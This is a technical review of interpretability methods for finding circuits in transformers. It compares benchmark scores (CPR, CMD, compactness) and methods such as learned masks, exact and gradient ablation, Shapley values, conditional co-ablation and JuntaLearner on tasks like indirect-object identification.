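DiscoGP has the largest logit difference in the table and by far the largest divergence from the full model. Haider and colleagues treat a higher logit difference as better, but a circuit's logit difference can be higher because the circuit matches the full model less closely. The main benchmark for these methods has the same problem.

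### What the weight-sparse study compares

The most quoted number in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) is a 16-fold reduction in circuit size. It compares circuits found by the same learned-mask method in two kinds of model, an ordinary dense transformer and one trained with most of its weights fixed at zero. Both models predicted Python code about equally well.

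For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, Gao and colleagues used learned masks to look for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss below a target, usually 0.15. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation. The dense model's circuits were on average about 16 times as large as the sparse model's. This is evidence that sparse training makes behaviour easier to isolate, but it doesn't show that masks find smaller circuits than rankings do. If mask training gets stuck more often in the dense model, the true ratio is below 16.

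Gao and colleagues' study shows that trained masks can leave unnecessary parts in a circuit. They removed some leftover units by hand because deleting them hardly changed the loss. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, they also merged a few apparently redundant units into one and rescaled it to compensate. A mask cannot merge units because it can only keep or remove each one.

### The benchmark

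The *MIB* benchmark from Mueller and colleagues lets researchers compare methods on the same prompts, models and type of ablation. Its circuit track has 12 combinations of task and model.

| Task | Models |
|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Addition | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Subtraction | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Simple multiple-choice questions | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
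| Easy science questions (ARC) | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Hard science questions (ARC) | Llama-3.1-8B |

A method can select either whole components (here, attention heads, MLP blocks and the input embedding) or the edges between them. The benchmark then measures faithfulness under resample ablation at ten circuit sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the components or edges.

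CPR is the area under the resulting curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and the line at 1. Both use a linear scale for circuit size, so circuits with 50% to 100% of the network take up half of the curve's width, while those with less than 1% take up less than a hundredth. A random ordering therefore gets a CPR of about 0.25, as Arora and colleagues point out, because its faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the network to all of it.

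The six-component model shows how the two summaries can disagree. The table gives each circuit's score as components are added in two orders. The intact model scores 8.

| Order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, F, B, E | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| A, C, D, E, F, B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The first order adds the harmful component E last, so its circuits of four and five components score higher than the intact model. This raises both CPR, where higher is better, and CMD, where lower is better, so a different order is best under each summary.

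A circuit that matched the full model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 0.999, the full width of the curve. Any higher CPR means that some of the circuits exceed the full model's score. Treating the width as 1, the two summaries are related by:

CMD = CPR − 1 + 2U

Here U is the area above the curve and below 1. Since U can't be negative, CMD is at least CPR − 1, which gives a lower limit on CMD from CPR alone.

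### Matryoshka Attribution on the leaderboard

The benchmark's leaderboard uses a secret test set. Arora and colleagues report that their edge-level circuits ranked first on the leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The lead ranged from 46% to 343% across combinations of task and model.

They also ran their own comparisons on the public data. At the edge level, Matryoshka Attribution averaged a CPR of 6.59 on the validation set, compared with 2.53 for Edge Pruning and 1.56 for EAP-IG. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, it reached 10.59. Ablating all 144 heads in the experiment described earlier lowered the logit difference by 3.68. If the gap between the intact and ablated models were also 3.68 here, a CPR of 10.59 would mean that the circuits, averaged over size, produced a logit difference about 39 above the ablated model's, more than ten times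 the full model's gap.

Edge-level circuits probably score higher because edges allow a finer choice. A mask over components keeps or removes a head's whole output, while a mask over edges can keep the output's paths to components that help the answer and cut its paths to those that oppose it. Finer units also scored higher on eight agreement and arithmetic tasks in Llama, where Matryoshka Attribution's average CPR was 1.45 when it chose among attention heads and MLP blocks, and 6.22 when it chose among MLP neurons. The average for integrated gradients rose only from 1.14 to 1.47. The component and neuron figures aren't exactly comparable, because the neuron version leaves the attention heads unablated and so has a different baseline.

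### The comparison with exact ablation

A gradient ranking can go wrong because it estimates the drop in performance from removing each component instead of measuring it, and because it doesn't account for how that drop changes when other components are missing. A ranking by exact ablation has only the second problem, so comparing it with a learned mask is the better test of whether choosing components together matters.

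Arora and colleagues ran this test for whole components. The table gives averages over the 12 validation combinations. The number of passes is per task and counts forward passes for exact ablation and backward passes for the other methods. Compactness, their alternative to CPR, measures how often the circuit prefers the right answer to the counterfactual one. It is averaged over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits much more weight.

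| Method | CPR | Compactness | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation, denoising | 0.28 | 0.06 | 63,000–144,000 |
| Exact ablation, noising | 1.15 | 0.41 | 63,000–144,000 |
| One gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100–1,000 |
| Five averaged gradients | 0.82 | 0.29 | 500–5,000 |
| Ten averaged gradients | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Hard concrete mask, one size | 1.35 | 0.36 | 3,000 |
| Sigmoid mask with falling temperature, one size | 1.48 | 0.31 | 3,000 |
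| Matryoshka Attribution, learning removed | 1.33 | 0.47 | 500 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, ten times the training | 2.30 | 0.50 | 5,000 |

On the public test set, Matryoshka Attribution beat exact noising on all 12 combinations, by 0.92 on average. Exact denoising scored little better than a random order, even though it runs a forward pass for every component and prompt. This fits the earlier finding that denoising misses components that depend on others.

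Averaging ten gradients also beat exact noising, even though it is only an approximation. In the six-component model, averaging gradients helps because it measures A while B is partly disabled. Something similar could explain the benchmark result, but nobody has tested this.

Most of exact noising's disadvantage in compactness comes from the indirect-object task in the two largest models.

| Combination | Exact noising | Ten averaged gradients | Matryoshka Attribution |
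|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Addition, Llama | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hard science questions, Llama | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Without the two indirect-object rows, Matryoshka Attribution's average lead over exact noising in compactness falls from 0.07 to 0.02. Ignoring interactions therefore appears to worsen results seriously on some tasks and only a little on others. Backup heads don't clearly explain the failures. Researchers discovered them on the indirect-object task, but in GPT-2 small, where exact noising does fairly well (0.38 against 0.41). Compactness is also a coarse measure here. Several methods have exactly the same score on some of Llama's tasks, so it may miss differences between their circuits.

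The rankings disagree mainly about MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka Attribution did, but ranked MLP blocks very differently. Exact ablation and the stronger gradient methods agreed more closely with Matryoshka Attribution on both heads and blocks. Much of the work on the indirect-object circuit covers only attention heads, and a comparison restricted to them would miss most of this disagreement.

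### What learning adds

Even exact ablation doesn't isolate interactions completely, because it ranks components by the damage their removal does to the intact model, whereas Matryoshka Attribution trains directly on the benchmark's measure, the logit difference of partly ablated models. A fairer test would be a greedy search that measures this logit difference exactly and repeats the measurements after each choice. GPT-2 small has only 157 components, counting the MLP blocks and the input, so such a search is feasible, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

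The version with learning removed comes closer to a controlled experiment because it uses the same number of examples and passes. It scores about the same as averaged gradients, as the theory behind the first training step would suggest. Restoring learning, which updates the mask during training, raises CPR from 1.33 to 2.06, with an increase on all 12 combinations on the test set.

Learning the ranking raises average compactness only from 0.47 to 0.48. A ranking built from the same gradients is almost as good as a trained one when judged by whether a small circuit picks the right answer. Learning mainly increases the margin in favour of that answer.

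At the edge level, ranking by compactness reverses the order of the leaderboard. EAP-IG averages 0.93, Matryoshka Attribution 0.83 and Edge Pruning 0.56. EAP-IG beats Edge Pruning on compactness in all 12 combinations, although Edge Pruning has the higher CPR in nine. Drawing small budgets more often during training can close most of Matryoshka Attribution's compactness gap, but it lowers CPR from 6.59 to 6.29. A researcher who wanted the smallest working circuit would therefore choose the wrong version by relying on the leaderboard score alone.

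### The comparison with older masks

Matryoshka Attribution also beat the older mask methods on CPR. For whole components, it scored 0.44 higher on the test set than hard concrete gates and 0.59 higher than sigmoid masks with a falling temperature. Each of those methods trained a mask for one circuit size, and the benchmark then used the trained weights as a ranking for all ten sizes.

When Arora and colleagues instead trained a separate mask for each of several sizes and used the best fit at every point on the curve, the lead over both methods shrank to 0.21. Much of the improvement over single masks therefore comes from training one ordering for all sizes. Training the separate masks also took about 50 times as much computation as training the single ordering.

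The size chosen for a single mask also affects its score. Choosing a smaller size improved compactness but lowered CPR, as expected, because large circuits contribute most of the area that CPR measures. Tuning a mask for the highest CPR therefore tends to favor settings that are poor at finding small circuits.

The training objective of uniform gradient sampling explains why the method looks much weaker in a retest than its 2024 results suggested. The retest used the published circuits, which covered only three combinations.

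| Combination | Sampling CPR | EAP-IG CPR | Sampling compactness | EAP-IG compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.96 | 2.02 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Indirect object, Qwen | 0.98 | 1.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Uniform gradient sampling has a CPR close to 1 in each case. Li and Janson designed the method to reproduce the full model's output, and a circuit that did this perfectly at every size would score 0.999. Ranking the methods' quality by the CPR column would therefore penalise uniform gradient sampling for matching the full model. The two methods are nearly equal on compactness.

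Differences in tuning complicate all these comparisons. Arora and colleagues tuned the masks' learning rates on the validation set and gave the older masks six times as many training steps as their own, but they kept the benchmark's original number of examples for the gradient methods. Averaging gradients over ten steps instead of five raised the mean CPR from 0.82 to 1.30, so a comparison with the five-step version would have made masks look much better than they are. Going from ten steps to 30 brought no further gain, so adding more steps would not close the remaining gap.

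The lead in CPR over each tested baseline was consistent enough to be statistically significant in Arora and colleagues' paired rank test, which corrected for multiple comparisons. But the 12 combinations come from only four models, and five of the non-GPT tasks use the same Llama model or closely related questions, so the combinations are not 12 independent pieces of evidence.

### What a lead in CPR means

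Every method in the earlier table with a CPR above 1 must produce some circuits that score higher than the full model. This usually happens because the circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer, such as E in the six-component model or the negative name mover L10H7 in GPT-2 small.

The effect can be large when strong components cancel. Suppose some components add 20 to the logit difference and others subtract 16, leaving 4. A circuit with only the supporting components has a faithfulness of 20/4 = 5. It shows which parts can promote the answer, but it describes the full model poorly because the model's preference is a fifth as strong.

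Matryoshka Attribution's loss rewards a larger logit difference without limit, so training can keep increasing the circuit's logit difference after it matches the full model's. A gradient ranking also uses the logit difference, but it can't keep adjusting the selection to increase it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026). The paper introduces a competing method, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of components do the most damage when removed together. They scored both methods on the public test set, with each method choosing among whole components. They reported 1 − CMD, so higher is better, and the maximum is 1 for each combination and 12 in total.

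JuntaLearner totalled 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution 1.0. Matryoshka Attribution kept the higher CPR, but most of its lead came from the area above 1.

This test favours JuntaLearner, whose developers chose the comparison and used Matryoshka Attribution circuits trained for a different goal. Matryoshka Attribution might do much better on CMD if it were trained to match the full model's logit difference. But JuntaLearner had only one run per combination and almost no tuning on the benchmark, so repeated runs or heavy tuning don't explain the result.

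The test also concerns different circuits from those that scored 5.6 on the leaderboard, which consisted of edges. The formula above sets a limit for those circuits, so they don't need to be re-evaluated to establish it. With an average CPR of 5.6, 1 − CMD can average at most about −3.6 per combination, or about −43 in total.

By the same formula, a total of 1.0 over 12 combinations implies an average CPR of at most 1.92 for Matryoshka Attribution. Arora and colleagues report 2.06 on the public test set, or 2.03 averaged over three training runs, so the circuits or the scoring must have differed slightly between the two papers. The difference in CPR is far too small to affect the comparison with 9.1.

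### Why CMD is not enough either

A circuit can have a high CMD and still be useful. A random order has a CPR of about 0.25 and almost never exceeds the full model, so its 1 − CMD is also about 0.25. Its total over 12 combinations would be about 3, three times Matryoshka Attribution's score. Yet Matryoshka Attribution's small circuits can usually do the task, which a random half of the network usually can't.

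CMD counts deviations above and below the full model's logit difference equally, so a circuit with twice that logit difference and a circuit with none both have a distance of 1. This may be acceptable for studying how the model arrives at its usual confidence, but it is unsuitable for finding which components can produce the answer.

Both summaries also give too little weight to small circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues illustrate this with two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One circuit recovers the behaviour from the smallest sizes onward, while the other recovers none of it until it includes about 1% of the components, and then overshoots.

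| Curve | CPR | 1 − CMD | Capped, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers early | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Recovers late, then overshoots | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The last column averages faithfulness over the logarithm of circuit size and counts any value above 1 as 1. The cap removes the reward for overshooting without adding a penalty, and the logarithm gives more weight to small circuits. The curve that recovers early ranks first only on this score.

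On the benchmark, this third score favours Matryoshka Attribution over JuntaLearner because its average faithfulness curve rises sooner, so overshoot doesn't fully explain its advantage on faithfulness. The evidence still supports a narrower claim than the leaderboard suggests. The method is good at finding small sets of components that can produce the answer, but its larger circuits exaggerate the model's preference for that answer.

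### The cost of each method

For whole components, Matryoshka Attribution needed 500 training examples per task, with one forward and one backward pass for each. Exact ablation took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes more compute than a forward pass, but only by a small factor, so training took far less compute than exact ablation.

The difference is greater for edges. Matryoshka Attribution used 5,000 examples at this level, and uniform gradient sampling used between 7,200 and 114,000. Ranking GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges by exact ablation on just 100 pairs of prompts would take about 3.2 million forward passes. Gradient rankings still need the least compute, between 100 and 10,000 backward passes depending on the number of examples and steps.

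The number of passes alone doesn't determine running time, because a small model can process many ablations at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues timed JuntaLearner against exact ablation of single heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact ablation took 97 minutes. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, training was two to eight times slower than exact ablation, which took only seconds or minutes. There is therefore little reason to use an approximation to save time when ablating heads in a small model.

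Memory can matter more than time for edge masks, because Edge Pruning must store every component's output separately. Haider and colleagues avoid this by masking components and neurons instead of edges. They report using 3 to 11 times less GPU memory than earlier methods and running Llama-3.1-8B on a single 40-gigabyte GPU.

These figures exclude the search for good training settings, which takes another full training run for each setting tried. For whole components, Matryoshka Attribution needed only its learning rate tuned, and a wide range of values worked.

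## Scoring a component in the company of others

One-shot rankings measure the effect of removing each component from an otherwise intact model, while training a learned mask changes which other components are removed. Several methods score each component individually, as a ranking does, but with other components also missing, as in mask training.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to a neural network, a researcher starts with every component ablated, restores them one at a time in a random order, and records how much the score rises as each one returns. A component's Shapley value is the average rise it produces over all possible orders.

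In the six-component model, A adds 4 points if it returns before B and nothing if it returns after B. Each happens in half of the orders, so A and B each get a value of 2. C adds 4 points only if D has already returned, and D only if C has, so they also get 2 each. E gets −1 and F gets 1. The values sum to 8, the score of the full model, because the gains in any one order sum to 8.

In terms of the interactions defined earlier, the value of component k is:

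Shapley value of k = Σ I(T)/|T|, over all sets T that contain k

The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, so A gets 0 + 4/2 = 2 and C gets 4 − 4/2 = 2. The gradient of a learned mask is similar, but it weights each interaction by the probability that its other members are absent. If every component is present with the same probability t, averaging the gradient over all t from 0 to 1 gives exactly the Shapley value.

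Because the division is equal, redundancy and dependence look the same. The values of A, C and D sum to 6, as do those of A, B and C, but the first set scores 8 on its own and the second only 4. A researcher who keeps the top three components must choose among four tied components, and half of the possible choices lose 4 points.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires testing every subset of components, so researchers sample random orders of the components instead. Gong and colleagues cite Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method that averages a neuron's effect over many subsets in this way. One random order of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 145 runs per prompt, about as many as ranking every head by exact ablation, and a stable average needs many orders.

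### Regression on random ablations

Another way to get additive scores is to fit them to the results of joint ablations. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did this mainly for image classifiers:

1. Choose a random 5% or 10% of the components and set their weights to zero.
2. Record the margin on one image, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.
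3. Repeat this 50,000 to 200,000 times.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of remaining components. Each component's coefficient is its score for that image.

They tested the scores on new random subsets. In a ResNet-50 with 22,720 convolutional filters, ablating 5% removes about 1,136 filters at once. The margins predicted from the scores had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins. Adding up the effects of ablating each filter alone gave a correlation of only 0.34.

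These figures suggest that typical joint ablations are only partly additive. Squaring the correlations suggests that the fitted scores explain roughly 42% of the variation and the single drops roughly 12%. Some of the unexplained variation may be estimation error, since the regression estimated 22,720 scores from 100,000 ablations. The gap between the two methods shows that a filter's effect in the intact model poorly predicts its average effect when a twentieth of the network is missing.

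The predictions became slowly less accurate as more components were removed. For a smaller network trained on the CIFAR-10 images, the correlation was 0.74 when 10% of the filters were ablated, the fraction used in fitting, and 0.68 when 15% were. Shah and colleagues also report that the method's scores were predictive for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

Even very accurate predictions can miss a backup. If an experimenter ablates each component independently with a fixed probability, the regression score approaches the component's average effect under those ablations. For the six-component model, this gives:

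| Component | Single drop | Regression, 10% ablated | Regression, 50% ablated | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, and likewise B | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| C, and likewise D | 4 | 3.6 | 2 | 2 |
| E | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 10% ablation, the sum of these scores explains 91% of the variation in the model's output, yet A and B rank below F. Only 1% of the random ablations remove both A and B, so their redundancy hardly affects the fit. With 50% ablation, the scores properly reflect the importance of A and B but explain only 69% of the variation. A good fit to random ablations is therefore little evidence that the scores can predict the effect of removing components chosen because they perform the same function. Erramilli deliberately sampled such sets when testing the Mary and John circuit.

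Additive scores can still be good enough for choosing what to remove. Shah and colleagues ablated the eight filters, out of 22,720, whose scores were most specific to images of chain-link fences. Accuracy on that class fell from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy barely changed. They had trained another network to label any image with a small blue square as an aeroplane. Removing 25 of its filters raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%.

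### Scores for combinations: GCPD and GWPD

MacLeod and colleagues score each interaction separately instead of dividing it among components. They propose two decompositions. The generalized cumulant product decomposition (GCPD) explains a function's average output, and the generalized Wick product decomposition (GWPD) explains its output on one input.

Let f be a function of two inputs, X and Y. On real prompts the two may vary together, and resampling them separately breaks that link. The GCPD measures how much the link matters on average:

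K(X,Y) = average of f with X and Y from the same prompt − average of f with X and Y from different prompts

If f simply multiplies its inputs, K is their covariance, so *Generalized Wick Decompositions* calls it the generalized covariance. The GWPD's interaction term for particular values x and y is:

W(x,y) = f(x,y) − E[f(x,Y)] − E[f(X,y)] + 2E[f, different prompts] − E[f, same prompt]

Suppose f = xy, and each input is 1 or −1 equally often. If the inputs are independent, K is 0 and W(1,1) is 1, because the output of 1 comes entirely from the combination of the two inputs. If the inputs always match, K is 1 and W(1,1) is 0, because the average output over prompts is already 1.

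Researchers can treat components as inputs by copying parts of the network so that each path can receive its own prompt. MacLeod and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues came close to measuring K for the name movers and their backups when they compared the backups' effects before and after knocking out the name movers. MacLeod and colleagues also suggest monitoring deployed models for interactions that never appeared during supervised testing, which could be a sign that a model is working in a new way.

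The GCPD has one term for every way of dividing the inputs into groups, so three inputs give 5 terms and ten give 115,975. The GWPD has one term for every subset of the inputs. The work includes proofs and sample code but no measurements on a transformer, and a researcher would still need a rule for turning the scores for combinations into a circuit.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid measuring each interaction separately by asking a narrower question. Given a set of important components that a researcher already knows, which others become more important once that set is gone? Their method, conditional co-ablation (July 2026), works as follows:

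1. Choose the known components, called the primary set.
2. Ablate every other component alone in the intact model and record how all the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set, which gives a new baseline.
4. Ablate every other component again, on top of the primary set, and record the change from the new baseline.
5. Rank the components by how much the size of their effect grew between steps 2 and 4.

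The size of an effect is a weighted variance of the logit changes:

size(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², averaged over prompts

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift that is the same for every token, since it doesn't affect the probabilities. The measure doesn't require labels with the correct answer. For the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers, the method takes 284 runs per prompt and no backward passes.

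In the six-component model, the squared drop can stand in for this measure. If the researcher supplies A as the primary set, B's effect grows from 0 to 16 and no other component's effect changes, so B ranks first. If the researcher supplies C, D's effect shrinks from 16 to 0 and no component's effect grows, so the method misses B, because it finds backups only for the components the researcher removes.

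#### Why intact-model scores can fail completely

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to a large class of scores. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it has been removed. A backup b and an irrelevant component n both have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0. The logits are:

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q) × b] w

Here z₀ is the contribution of the rest of the model and w is the direction in which the primary set pushes the logits. In the intact model q is 1, so the bracket equals 1 for any value of b. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and the derivative with respect to b is (1 − q)w, which is zero. The component n doesn't appear in the formula, so its drop and derivative are also zero. Any score computed from a component's activation, derivative and single drop is therefore the same for b and n.

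Once the primary set is ablated, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. Ablating b now removes w from the logits, while ablating n still has no effect. Conditional co-ablation gives b a positive score and n a score of zero.

The proof does not rule out other kinds of evidence from the intact model. Co-activation, for example, ranks heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers across prompts. It finds the backups in GPT-2 small almost as well as conditional co-ablation does, though it also requires knowing which heads are the name movers. The real backups also aren't completely dormant, so intact-model scores do slightly better than chance.

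#### Recovering the known backups

The main test was to find the eight documented backup heads among the 141 candidates. The score is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ordering scores 0.5.

| What the ranking uses | Where it is measured | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score | Intact model | 0.665 |
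| Ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Same gradient score | Name movers removed | 0.779 |
| Growth in gradient score | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing scores before and after the removal. The gradient score does almost as well as exact ablation when the researcher takes the same difference. Scoring heads only after the removal is much less effective, because heads that were already important stay near the top of the ranking.

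Higher-order interactions mattered little. A version that summed only the pair interactions between each candidate and the three name movers reached 0.927, but it needed about twice as many runs.

An AUC of 0.941 can seem more precise than it is when only 8 of the 141 ranked heads are backups. The top eight heads included four of the backups, and the top 20 included about six.

The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Using the 16 best matches as primary sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the method isn't just responding to general damage. An incomplete primary set did no harm, since one name mover alone gave an AUC of 0.94. Adding four irrelevant heads to the name movers was worse, lowering the AUC to 0.74.

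The test somewhat favours the method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the same name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the five heads they had chosen using only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation 0.444, although three of the five heads are also on Wang and colleagues' list.

#### Completing a circuit

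A circuit that includes the backups should respond to the loss of the name movers as the full model does. Gong and colleagues measured how far the logit difference fell when they removed the name movers from the full model, and how far it fell when they removed them with only the circuit's heads running. The gap between the two falls is the circuit's incompleteness. It was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and 0.24 after they added the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation. Adding the documented backups instead gave 0.30, and adding random heads gave 0.50.

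Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal did even better, at 0.18, though it was worse at finding the backups. A method can evidently match the size of the model's response without finding the heads that produce it. Gong and colleagues also removed each selection of heads along with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The logit difference was off by 0.99 on average for conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for the ranking by effect after removal.

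Evidence from other models is weaker. On each of eight models, Gong and colleagues removed four heads that help continue a repeated sequence, along with ten heads chosen by the method being tested, and divided the damage by the damage from ten random heads. Averaged over model families, the ratio was 6.70 for conditional co-ablation, 6.86 for the best intact-model gradient score and 4.20 for single ablation. Qwen2.5-7B alone accounts for much of the first two averages. Without it, conditional co-ablation averages 3.55 and single ablation 4.41. Any head whose removal does damage also raises the ratio, even if it was already important in the intact model, so the test can't isolate backups.

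The main limitation is still that the researcher must supply the primary set. Gong and colleagues treat finding this set as a separate problem, and on a new task it may be the harder one. If two components completely hide each other's effects, as A and B do, neither stands out in a single-ablation ranking, so the researcher has no reason to include either in the set.

### JuntaLearner

JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), needs no primary set. It searches for sets whose joint ablation does the most damage, and turns the search into a ranking:

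1. Give every component an inclusion score of zero.
2. Add random noise to all the scores and select the k components with the highest totals. Draw several sets in this way.
3. For each set, optionally choose some later components outside it and hold them at their normal values.
4. Ablate the set and measure the fall in the logit difference.
5. Adjust the inclusion scores by gradient descent so that more damaging sets become more likely.
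6. Reduce k once the leading components have stopped changing, and continue from the same scores.

The default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 for Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. Large sets make it likely that a component and its backup are ablated together, while small sets help to separate useful components from those that happened to be grouped with useful ones.

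Because Adam evens out the size of the updates, a weak but steady effect can end up with the same inclusion score as a strong one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore base the final ranking on the sum of each component's gradients over the whole run, rather than directly on the inclusion scores. Before summing, they rescale every step to a similar size and cap unusually large values.

Removing random sets of three components from the six-component model is enough to show that A matters. The average drop is 4.4 for sets that contain A and 3.6 for sets that don't, and the figures for B, C and D are the same. The largest drop is 8, from removing A, B and either C or D. Greedy removal stopped at 5 because it never tried A and B together. But with sets of one, A's drop is zero again, so the last stage of training on GPT-2 small favours the same components as a single-ablation ranking.

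#### Holding components at their normal values

Step 3 prevents later components from compensating. Suppose A supplies 4 points and a backup supplies the same 4 points only when A is missing. Ablating A alone doesn't change the score. If the experimenter holds the backup at its normal output of zero, ablating A lowers the score by the full 4 points. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the held components witnesses, a term from the philosophical and mathematical study of causes.

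In GPT-2 small, with all other heads free to respond, ablating the backup name movers as a group did more damage (0.74) than ablating the name movers (0.14). When the damage was averaged over choices of which components to hold fixed, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

Holding a component at its normal value helps only if the ablation would have changed its output. In the six-component model, B's output is the same whether or not A is present, and a later step doesn't use the surplus when both are. If A were ablated while B was held, the model would still keep the 4 points. Only ablating A and B together would show that these components matter.

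Holding components fixed lowered the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task but less faithful and less necessary. The default settings for all three models hold no components fixed.

### The fifteen-cell comparison

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of three models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were the Mary and John task, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated word list, and tracking which object is in which box. They considered only attention heads as candidates.

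They scored each ranking on necessity, faithfulness and specificity. Specificity is the circuit's necessity for its own task minus the average damage that removing it does to the other tasks. Each score is the capped, logarithmic average described earlier, which gives small circuits more weight. The table shows the mean over the fifteen cells, with the lowest cell in brackets.

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
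|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 (0.38) | 0.61 (0.38) | 0.54 (0.28) |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 (0.38) | 0.59 (0.32) | 0.48 (0.21) |
| Exact single-head ablation, signed ranking | 0.64 (0.37) | 0.59 (0.31) | 0.47 (0.12) |
| Exact single-head ablation, absolute ranking | 0.56 (0.29) | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.40 (0.13) |
| EAP, signed ranking | 0.56 (0.31) | 0.53 (0.28) | 0.45 (0.22) |
| EAP, absolute ranking | 0.39 (−0.07) | 0.43 (0.15) | 0.31 (−0.11) |
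| EAP-IG, signed ranking | 0.51 (−0.03) | 0.48 (0.07) | 0.29 (−0.10) |
| EAP-IG, absolute ranking | 0.44 (0.13) | 0.44 (0.24) | 0.20 (−0.11) |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 (0.24) | 0.58 (0.42) | 0.36 (−0.03) |

With one default setting per model, JuntaLearner scores almost the same as signed exact ablation. It leads by 0.01 on necessity and specificity, and the two are equal on faithfulness to two decimal places. How researchers treat negative effects matters far more, since ranking exact drops by their signed value instead of their absolute size raises necessity by 0.08.

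The tuned setting leads by more, especially on specificity (0.54 against 0.47). But for each cell and measure, Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the best of 24 to 76 configurations by the same kind of score that the table reports. Signed exact ablation has no comparable settings to choose from. Part of the tuned lead could therefore come from selecting configurations that scored well by chance.

The models differ in ways that are not visible in the averages. On GPT-2 small, signed exact ablation, signed EAP and the default setting score within a few hundredths of one another on almost every task and measure. On Llama, the default setting beats all the attribution baselines on all three measures when the five tasks are combined.

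Matryoshka Attribution beats the default setting on faithfulness in eight of the fifteen cells but loses on necessity in twelve and on specificity in thirteen. The training goals explain much of this pattern. During training, Matryoshka Attribution ablates what is outside the circuit and JuntaLearner ablates the circuit itself, so each does best on the measure closest to its training.

The results for EAP-IG show why necessity scores should be checked against the effects of removal on other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, its signed ranking matched the strongest methods on necessity for four of the five tasks, but its specificity was negative on three. It often ranked the same heads highest for different tasks, so removing them damaged the model generally.

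### What the near tie means

On average, the method that ablates sets of heads did not clearly beat the one that ablates single heads, as it should have if interactions routinely ruined rankings. The fifteen cells are therefore evidence against the broad claim that single-ablation rankings are unreliable, at least for choosing attention heads whose removal stops a behaviour.

This is compatible with the large interactions in the Mary and John circuit, because a ranking depends only on order. If compensation halved the drop of every important head, predictions of joint drops would be badly wrong, but the ranking would stay the same. Interactions harm the ranking only when they move a head past others, as they do with L9H6, the name mover whose removal improves the score. One misplaced head among 25 has a limited effect on an average over many circuit sizes.

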